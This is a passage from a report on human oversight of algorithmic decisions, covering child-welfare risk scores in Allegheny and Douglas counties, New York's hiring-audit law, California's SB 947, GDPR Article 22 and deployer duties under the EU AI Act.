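This weakens the incentive that makes NASA's system attractive to pilots. In the earlier example, a waiver made reporting worthwhile because the FAA had a one in ten chance of discovering the violation anyway. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected penalty for staying silent is only 0.1, while the burden of writing the report is still 0.5. A caseworker who cares about the claimant may report the mistake regardless, but immunity gives her little extra reason to do so, because she was already very unlikely to be punished.

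An agency that wants honest reports therefore has to look for errors as well as forgive them. Random checks, planted cases and appeal results passed back to the caseworker all raise the chance that she learns of a mistake, and that her manager does too. If the manager punishes her for it, the caseworker may start to override outputs she thinks are right, as in the earlier model when every wrong acceptance was traced back to her.

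### Protection from blame and the idea of a just culture

A family that has lost its home after a wrongful refusal may see this protection as an excuse, because nobody will lose their job, the reports are confidential, and the agency describes the error as a learning opportunity. Immunity could also make some overseers careless, since a person who can escape a penalty by reporting a mistake has less reason to avoid making it.

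Safety specialists reply with the idea of a "just culture". The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines this as one in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and deliberate violations are not tolerated. The FAA's waiver similarly excludes deliberate violations and crimes. Its limit on people with a violation in the previous five years also stops pilots from relying on it repeatedly.

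A common test is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. Suppose a caseworker approved a wrongful refusal after 20 seconds because her quota left no more time, and everyone else in the office works at the same speed. Punishing her would change nothing, since her replacement would have the same quota. But if her colleagues spend ten minutes on each file and she has been approving hers unread to leave early, discipline is reasonable.

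For a manager, enforcing rules can conflict with forgiving errors, because any reported error may also be a broken rule. Hannes Leroy, who led a study of 54 nursing teams in Belgium, argues that a climate of safety needs both. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, his team examined whether head nurses acted on what they told their staff about safety, and how this related to nurses' willingness to report errors. If a head nurse tells her staff to follow a protocol but skips it herself, they have little reason to believe her promise not to punish them for reporting errors.

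In most organisations, the employer decides what counts as negligence. An employer who set an impossible quota has an interest in finding the caseworker careless. The FAA avoids part of this problem because it regulates the airlines but does not employ their pilots. In a benefits agency, an outside reviewer could judge serious cases and examine the quota as well as the caseworker's conduct.

The family also needs its money back and a correct decision, and the agency can provide both without punishing anyone. Compensation should not depend on showing that a particular caseworker was at fault. If it did, every caseworker who admitted an error would be giving evidence against herself, and the next family would find it harder to learn what went wrong.

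## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: workers who did overrule the score

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Under county policy, a high enough score makes an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor objects. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors refused 21 per cent of these investigations in the tool's first two years. Polish employment advisers, who also had to justify each override in writing, changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Overseers therefore do not always defer to software, but it is harder to tell whether the refusals in Allegheny County led to better decisions.

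### From the telephone call to the decision

A teacher who thinks a pupil is being neglected might call the hotline. The call screener asks about the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records, which include earlier reports, criminal history and use of public health services. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and passes everything to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. An investigation can get a family help, but it can also harm them, and it may end with a child in foster care.

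The county introduced the tool in August 2016. For each child, the first version estimated how likely another report was within two years if the county did not investigate, and how likely foster care placement was within two years if it did. It did not predict abuse itself. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed only the highest score among all the children in the report. If a girl scored 6 and 12 and her brother scored 15 and 4, staff saw a 15.

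When any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen showed that staff had to investigate. Only a supervisor could override this requirement, and she had to document her reasons. At lower scores, both the screener and the supervisor were free to disagree with the score. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, so the studies exclude those reports.

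A second version followed in November 2018. It does not use records of welfare payments, it partly accounts for the type of allegation, and its default for the lowest-risk reports is no investigation unless a supervisor disagrees. The county was still using it in 2022, when Cheng and colleagues published their study.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

Until the end of 2017, a fault in the first version made some database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. It would have been unethical to create such errors deliberately in real families' cases, but because they had already happened, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones for 11,802 reports.

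| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation mandatory | All such cases, right or wrong | 66% |
| Investigation mandatory | Not mandatory | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

Staff were particularly good at finding children whose scores were too low. Children who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The county's later decisions suggest that staff were right about many of them. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15 per cent of the others. The caseworkers who visit families do not see the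 score, so it could not have directly influenced their view.

These results do not show that staff could recognise a wrong score. A screener who ignored the score and read the file carefully would have produced much the same pattern, because the correct score was based largely on the same records. But staff did not ignore the score completely. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71 per cent afterwards.

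Staff also missed many errors. More than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label still led to an investigation, and most overrides probably had nothing to do with the fault. If one label in ten was wrong, staff would have overridden 340 of every 1,000 mandatory labels, but only 43 of those 340 would have been mistaken. In the other 297 cases, the tool would have calculated the score correctly and the supervisor would have disagreed that the case should be investigated.

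De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault itself if the screen had listed the data behind each score. Instead, staff limited the damage case by case for well over a year while the tool kept producing wrong scores. They needed someone else to look for a pattern across cases.

### The gap between Black and white children

Black children in the county receive high scores more often than white children. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions that staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with an imaginary policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. They first estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using the tool. The county then pointed out errors in how the data identified individual children and supplied a better set. Stapleton, Cheng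 and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with these results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
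| Tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Automatic decisions would have more than doubled the gap. The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 partly because it seemed to produce about as many investigations as staff ordered, but on the corrected data it would have produced about a quarter more. Even with the much stricter cut-off in the last row, the gap is wider than the one staff produced.

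The first two rows are almost the same, so staff mostly prevented the tool from widening a gap that already existed. Some of their apparent disagreement was with scores they never saw, because the researchers compared their decisions with the correct scores even for the period when the screen showed wrong ones. A gap is also not necessarily unfair, since one group of children may be in greater danger. To judge whether it is unfair, we would need to know which decisions were right.

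The evidence on whether staff or the tool made more accurate decisions is weak. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was better. An investigation also changes the chance of both outcomes, so nobody can know how a different decision would have turned out.

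To find out how staff had narrowed the gap, the researchers visited the office in July 2021 and observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Several said they paid no attention to race, while others took into account that racial bias might have influenced who made a report. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. In one case, a report about a family with a long history of such contact scored 20, but the screener saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody.

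### Pressure to agree

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) drew on the same visits and the same thirteen people to study how staff worked with the tool. They found that staff often agreed with it for reasons other than trust. At monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often supervisors had overridden mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some staff believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool", and some admitted ordering investigations against their own judgement.

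This pressure also affected cases where staff were free to disagree. One screener told the researchers that the score never changed her recommendation, but they later watched her switch one from no investigation to investigation. "I have to recommend it", she said, although the score was below the mandatory level. Overseers' accounts of their own independence may therefore be as unreliable as the JRC participants' reports of how much they relied on a system.

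The county designed the written justification partly as a way for staff to report bad scores. One supervisor said she usually got no sign that anyone had read hers. Others got replies, but these mostly explained why the score was right, and some staff found them dismissive or hostile. "The input does not feel like a two-way street", one said. Staff had largely given up sending feedback and thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before. The override figures come from 2016 to 2018, so they may overstate how readily staff overruled the tool by the time of the visits.

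Some of the disagreement arose because staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted what might happen over two years. Its designers intended this longer view to complement the screeners' judgement, but staff did not know how to combine the two. One screener objected that an investigation itself makes foster care more likely, because only the agency can remove a child. If she is right, a high score may partly predict the agency's own behaviour.

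The county published detailed documentation about the tool but deliberately told its own staff little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. Polish advisers got round similar secrecy by steering answers. Allegheny staff guessed scores before running the tool, or ran a report with and without one relative to see what changed. They learned a good deal this way but also drew some wrong conclusions. For example, they believed that a larger family always raised the score, when having more children lowered it.

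### Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado

Interviews rely on what people remember and are willing to say. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) had recordings of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers discuss each report together. The county uses a different tool, which also gives scores from 1 to 20. In a randomised trial, some teams saw the score after reaching an initial view, and others did not see it at all. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports.

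When the score agreed with the team, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me". Yet they most needed help with reports where the evidence was unclear. The screen also showed how likely foster care was at each score, but the researchers never heard anyone discuss it. A score of 20 meant a 35 per cent chance of foster care within two years, so most children with even the highest score would stay at home.

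When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually looked for a fault in the tool and kept their decision. They said that it relied too heavily on old records, exaggerated particular risks such as alcohol, or lacked information about the family's present situation. The researchers found only two cases out of 207 in which a high score changed the outcome, and in both the team had at first decided not to investigate. That proportion understates the tool's influence, because some teams never saw a score. But the researchers also found no statistically significant association between the scores and the decisions.

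The Douglas County teams formed a view before they saw the score and resisted automation bias, but they may have held on to that view too firmly. The recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, and teams with more experience of it may behave differently. Caseworkers also knew that researchers would watch the recordings, which may have affected their behaviour.

### What made it possible to overrule the tool

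In both counties, staff had information that the tool lacked. A caller might tell a screener that an accused relative was in prison, or that two parents were reporting each other during a custody dispute. Staff could also check the original records, so they could make sound decisions even when the tool processed those records incorrectly. A Cigna doctor signing a batch of denials had no such information in front of him.

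Staff also had time to use what they knew. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. In Allegheny County, the two supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues watched made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. A screener had prepared each report beforehand. Polish advisers usually had less time.

Workers could also talk to one another. At least two people handled every Allegheny report, and screeners in neighbouring cubicles often joined the discussion. Someone who doubted a score of 19 could ask whether a colleague saw anything in the allegations to justify it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these conversations also corrected individual biases, though they did not test this.

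De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience mattered too, because staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of hotline screening, found that less experienced staff followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. However, it found no evidence that experienced staff were better at compensating for the errors the fault had caused. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners in 2021, four of whom had never done the job without the tool.

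A less obvious condition was that obeying the tool cost the agency money. Accepting a high score meant paying for an investigation, whereas accepting the software's result at Cigna and naviHealth saved money. One screener thought the agency would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if it always followed the tool's recommendations. The share of reports it investigated stayed at about 45 per cent after the tool arrived, probably because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues say, it was already investigating as many as it could afford. The budget therefore made some overrides necessary, even though the analytics team discouraged them.

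A heavy workload can lead workers to override the score as well as discourage them from doing so, and an override made to save work is not evidence of careful judgement. One supervisor decided against investigating a report with a score of 13 partly to spare busy caseworkers. That may have been reasonable, since investigating one family takes time from another, but we can learn little from it about whether the score was right.

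### When the overseer is the one who is wrong

Workers who can overrule a score can also replace a good result with a bad one. In the Douglas County recordings, a caseworker explained a low score by saying that the tool had only one drunk-driving charge to go on, but that tool did not use parents' criminal records. The team may still have been right to worry about the child, since the report described more recent trouble. But workers who can always find a reason to think the tool is wrong will not learn much from it when it is right.

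*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that senior staff in Allegheny County were far more likely than their junior colleagues to order an investigation, even for reports with the same score and similar characteristics. Whether a family receives a visit may therefore depend on who is on duty.

Bias can also enter through overrides. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges' departures from a risk tool's recommendations made decisions more racially unequal than the recommendations were. The judges had discretion, like the Allegheny supervisors, but used it with the opposite effect. Professionals in the JRC's experiment also brought their own preferences to the choice of applicants.

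Scores can also make human decisions fairer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found in a child-protection field experiment that access to a score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that the score may have replaced stereotypes that workers relied on when they had nothing else to compare a child with. One Allegheny screener similarly said that when a house was dirty, she was never sure whether she was seeing a danger or judging the family by her own standards.

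More recent evidence supports giving people the score and letting them decide. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or entered foster care, and there were fewer new reports of maltreatment. Little changed for children at lower risk, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. But the experiment compared supervisors who had a score, which they were free to overrule, with supervisors who had none. It therefore shows that seeing a score can improve people's decisions, but it did not test whether they do better by overruling the score than by following it.

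De-Arteaga and colleagues come closest to showing that overrides improve decisions, because they had both a correct and an incorrect score for some children, and staff did better than the incorrect score. For ordinary disagreements, where the tool has worked as intended, an agency could ask experienced caseworkers to review a random sample of reports without seeing the score or the original decision. If they agreed with the supervisor more often than with the tool where the two had differed, the overrides would probably be doing some good. The sample would have to include reports that nobody investigated, since the agency may not hear again about a child wrongly left at home until someone else makes a report.

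## New York City and the European Union: meeting the letter of an oversight rule

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. When student investigators checked 391 employers, they found audits for 18. The other 373 may have broken the law, or it may not have applied to them. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own software does. Supervisors in Allegheny County used their power to overrule a score, but such a power can benefit an organisation even if nobody uses it, provided it satisfies a rule or keeps a stricter one from applying.

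Sociologists described this behaviour long before employers used hiring software. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to, and then keep those policies separate from daily work, which they called decoupling. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Lauren Edelman (1992) studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do. Many set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed commitment to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. Such symbolic compliance need not be dishonest. A bank's legal department may write a policy on human oversight in good faith while another department sets a quota that makes the policy impossible to follow.

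### New York's law and the employer who says that a person decides

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, using the same kind of ratio as the Jobindex study. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using software that selects women half as often as men if it publishes the figure, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

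The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has interpreted "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it

- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's judgement.

An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Sometimes this will be right, but software can determine the result without having the largest weight. Suppose a recruiter adds up three marks out of ten, one from the software, one for experience and one from a manager who has read the CV. Nearly everyone gets a 7 or 8 for the other two, while the software's marks range from 1 to 10. An applicant with marks of 9, 7 and 7 gets 23 points and beats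 one with 4, 8 and 8, who gets 20, although both of the other marks favoured the second applicant. The software has a third of the weight but largely decides the ranking. The department could argue that the software overruled the other two marks, but officials would have to see the recruiter's score sheets to know whether it had.

Wright and colleagues (2024) used 155 student investigators for the search of the 391 employers, which they report in *Null Compliance*. Besides the 18 audits, the investigators found 13 notices to candidates. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. An investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses it but considers itself exempt, or is breaking the law. The 18 audits would therefore mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the employers needed an audit, but only 9 per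 cent if 200 did.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the 0.8 rule of thumb. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because employers could, in effect, choose whether to publish an audit.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's helpline with calls about hiring software, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. These results suggest that weak enforcement explains some of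 the missing audits. However, the auditors called the 17 cases only potential violations because they too had to judge largely from what employers had published.

A rejected applicant is unlikely to complain about a score she has never seen, and an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell her about it. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year without an audit could cost about $546,500. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would still skip it when the chance of the full fine was below 3.7 per cent.

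The main weakness in the law's design is that a recruiter's involvement can remove the duty to audit, even though recruiters and audits catch different errors. Like the Polish advisers, a recruiter who reads one file at a time cannot see a pattern across thousands of them. An audit can reveal such patterns, but if it covers only totals, it cannot show whether the software was wrong about a particular applicant.

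### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to discipline and dismissal instead of hiring. Its definition of an automated decision system is much the same as New York's but omits "substantially", so it includes systems that merely assist a decision. But the main duties depend on how much the employer relies on the system. The table follows the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

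| How far the employer relies on the system | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Solely | It may not discipline or dismiss anyone on this basis |
| Primarily | Have a person corroborate the decision, notify the employee in writing, and describe the data it used about her if she asks |
| To a lesser extent | No review or notice under these provisions |

If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use the output for the decision. This gives the reviewer's judgement legal effect. But the law does not define "primarily", and the reviewer may use the same data as the system.

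Amazon's system at a Baltimore warehouse tracked how long each worker's scanner was idle, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an unsigned essay that draws on reporting by The Verge. A lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, while the company said supervisors could override it. Suppose a warehouse in California uses a similar system, and a worker's scanner is idle for forty minutes because she is helping an injured colleague. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find that the system measured the forty minutes correctly, but will have to ask someone to learn the reason. SB 947 lists witness interviews among the information a reviewer may use, but does not require them.

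Earlier drafts would have made this harder to avoid. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one version required an employer to order an "independent investigation" whenever it used a system to assist a disciplinary decision. According to a later legislative analysis, the investigation was required only when the employer relied primarily on the system. The final text replaced the investigation with corroboration.

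SB 947 improves on New York's law in one important respect, the burden of proof. Once the authorities have shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer planning to use the first defence therefore has reason to keep evidence of how its managers reached their decisions. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and can ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages. The law takes effect in July 2027, so nobody yet knows what courts will accept as corroboration.

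### When a decision is "solely" automated

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has made a similar distinction since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply when the person consents, a contract requires such a decision, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a real part in the original decision.

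European data protection authorities therefore had to say what counts as a real part. *Better Together?*, a 2025 article by the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi that shares its title with Grimon and Mills's child-protection study, quotes their guidance. To be more than a "token gesture", involvement has to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This test depends on what the overseer could do, so a trained Polish employment adviser might have passed it. The law let her change any profile, although advisers seldom did.

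A German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision and the lender that it had not calculated the score, leaving the applicant without an explanation from either.

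Legal scholars disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the ruling as a test of whether the automated result was decisive, even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. Corrêa and her co-authors interpret it as requiring that human involvement be significant and able to influence the outcome. A bank employee who understands the score, is allowed to reject it, and agrees with it 99 times in 100 probably meets Corrêa's standard but may fail Laux and Ruschemeier's.

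The ruling supports Laux and Ruschemeier's approach of examining practice as well as formal powers. But the referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, and the judges did not have to consider a careful reviewer who usually agreed with the score for good reasons. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a very low override rate could count as evidence that the score determines the outcome.

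### Humanwashing

If an organisation faces fewer duties when a person takes part in its decisions, it has a reason to advertise that person's involvement. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They criticise developers, companies and commentators who use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without explaining what the person does or whether it helps.

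The phrase "human in the loop" comes partly from engineering, where the sensors on a remote-controlled machine send readings to an operator, who sends instructions back. Someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants information and usually does not expect to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that neither sense describes a system that helps decide on loans or benefits. The decision goes out to an applicant, and its effects do not routinely return to the person who approved it. A bank can therefore truthfully say it has a human in the loop when an employee merely receives a list of refusals.

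They also cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but rose in creative ones. It also fell when the AI was better than the people, and rose when it was not. A person who checks an accurate tool can therefore make the results less accurate, as happened in the JRC's experiment. There may be other reasons to have a reviewer, such as hearing an applicant's objections, but a company that claims its reviewer reduces errors should provide evidence.

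Wilson and colleagues overstate the legal advantage of humanwashing when they write that the GDPR's right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. People can ask an organisation for their personal data however it makes its decisions, though their right to information about the logic involved may depend on whether the decision is automated. Wilson and colleagues' other example, a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, is more convincing. The directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. This gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without giving further detail.

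### What the AI Act requires of a deployer

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses a high-risk system to appoint an overseer, and doing so does not release them from their other duties. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, as well as safety components in some products. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission estimated that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market.

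The Act does have an exemption that may depend on a person's role. Under Article 6, a provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it checks for deviations from earlier decisions and is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a system that is only meant to support them, and that no authority has to approve the provider's decision beforehand. The exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, which narrows this gap, so a provider could not use it for software that predicts whether a particular applicant will repay a loan.

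Article 14 of the EU AI Act places human oversight alongside other protections. Oversight should reduce risks "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements" (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Those requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that fails to examine its training data for bias therefore breaks the Act even if every deployer has excellent reviewers.

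The provider also has to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can make exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Requiring two people makes the human check harder to skip, but both can still approve a match without looking closely.

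Articles 26 and 27 set out the deployer's main duties. It has to

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use;
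- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them; and
- in some cases, assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

The last duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

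This division of duties does not fit the causes of automation bias well. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and according to Laux and Ruschemeier, it appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. But workload, tiredness and the working environment also contribute to the bias, and the deployer controls these. A provider could put a warning on the screen and consider its duty done, while the deployer gives the reviewer twenty seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that the duty to support overseers should oblige deployers to address automation bias too. Their reading is plausible, but no court has yet confirmed it.

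Corrêa and her co-authors find a similar gap in the Act. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures without knowing where the system will operate, and the Act does not explicitly require the provider to work them out with the deployer before first use. Article 14 also does not mention organisational measures such as staffing. The deployer is free to organise its own resources, and they think this freedom also obliges it to define the overseer's tasks and test them. If the deployer does not do this, the responsibility falls on the overseer, who has the least power to change anything.

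### A bank with a reviewer and a log

A hypothetical bank uses software from an outside provider to score loan applicants once these duties apply. It assigns a trained employee with authority to reverse any refusal, follows the provider's instructions, keeps the log and completes the impact assessment. But it does not test the results for bias, follow up complaints or allow enough time for review. The software recommends 6,000 refusals a year, and the employee has 200 hours to review them, or two minutes each. The table gives a likely classification for each omission, although courts may decide otherwise.

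| What the bank leaves out | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test for bias | Usually lawful under the AI Act | The provider must examine the data for bias, and Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer to repeat this |
| An answer to a refused applicant who asks what part the score played | Breach | Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation |
| A search for patterns in complaints | Grey area | The bank must monitor the system, but the Act does not say how it should use complaints |
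| Enough time for review | Grey area | Overseers need "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum |

The first omission would be a breach if the provider's instructions told the bank to compare results for men and women. Discrimination law applies to the bank either way. The bank may be refusing women unlawfully without knowing it, and its reviewer is unlikely to notice.

The two rows on complaints show how a bank can answer every letter without noticing a fault in its software. Suppose the software treats maternity leave as a permanent fall in income. Forty women complain, and the bank accurately explains to each that her income had fallen. Anyone who read the forty letters together would see the problem. The bank would then have reason to think the system posed a risk, and would have to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank that never compares the letters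 can say it had no such reason, so the rule may give banks an incentive not to compare them. A court could respond that a bank with a proper monitoring system would have known. But the Act lets banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so the answer may depend on those rules.

The classification of review time depends on how much the bank allows. Two minutes may be enough to check an obvious refusal but not to telephone an employer. If the bank allowed only two seconds, it could hardly claim to support the reviewer, and the refusals would probably also count as solely automated under the GDPR. Between these extremes, a regulator would need evidence of what the reviewer could do in the time. The log could supply some of that evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention, so the log that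 helps the bank show compliance could also be used against it, much as Cigna's records were.

Proving that automation bias caused a particular wrong refusal would be much harder. One decision is rarely enough to show a bias, and recreating the reviewer's working conditions in an experiment is expensive. There may also be no agreed standard for the right result. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which the provider sets a minimum selection ratio of 0.8. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio is 0.75, which indicates unfairness by the provider's standard. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and European courts have relied more on context than on such figures. With so few applicants, interviewing one more woman would also raise the ratio to 1.

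### The deployer's side

A bank could reasonably object that careful review is expensive. Fifteen minutes for each of the 6,000 refusals would take 1,500 hours a year, close to a full-time job. At an assumed €50 an hour, this would cost €75,000, or €12.50 per refusal. A large bank can afford that, but a small lender also has to pay for legal advice, training and the impact assessment, and has fewer loans to spread the cost over. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that uncertainty about compliance may lead small businesses to put off using AI at all.

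Vague wording makes the cost hard to predict and leaves careful organisations unsure whether they have done enough. A bank's lawyers could not tell it how many minutes "necessary support" requires. European standards bodies have been developing more detailed guidance, but Langer, Lazar and Baum doubt that these bodies can easily turn ideas such as understanding a system's limits into something an inspector can check. One likely result is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. The bank with the two-minute reviews could tick both. The researchers add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, and an organisation could justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

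The bank can also say that some of these tasks belong to the provider. The bank did not build the software, cannot inspect the training data, and paid for a product that the provider had declared compliant. To test for racial bias, it would need to know applicants' ethnicity. Most lenders do not record this, and the GDPR restricts them from collecting it. The provider can say that it does not know how the bank's customers differ from the people in its data. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor its performance and can ask deployers for information. This should help, but only after the first applicants have received their decisions.

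More checking can also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the EU AI Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better. A cautious provider may encourage reviewers to override the system too often. A bank using the system to score loan applicants would then make more bad loans and turn down some creditworthy applicants because reviewers distrusted correct scores.

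These objections justify sharing the cost of expensive tests, and they may excuse a small lender from running its own experiments. They are a much weaker reason for a bank not to look for patterns in the complaint letters it already has.

None of this shows how deployers will behave under the AI Act, because the high-risk duties have not started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can already publish oversight policies, but their compliance with these duties cannot yet be measured. The delay also gives standards bodies more time to define adequate support.

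### The British committee's objection

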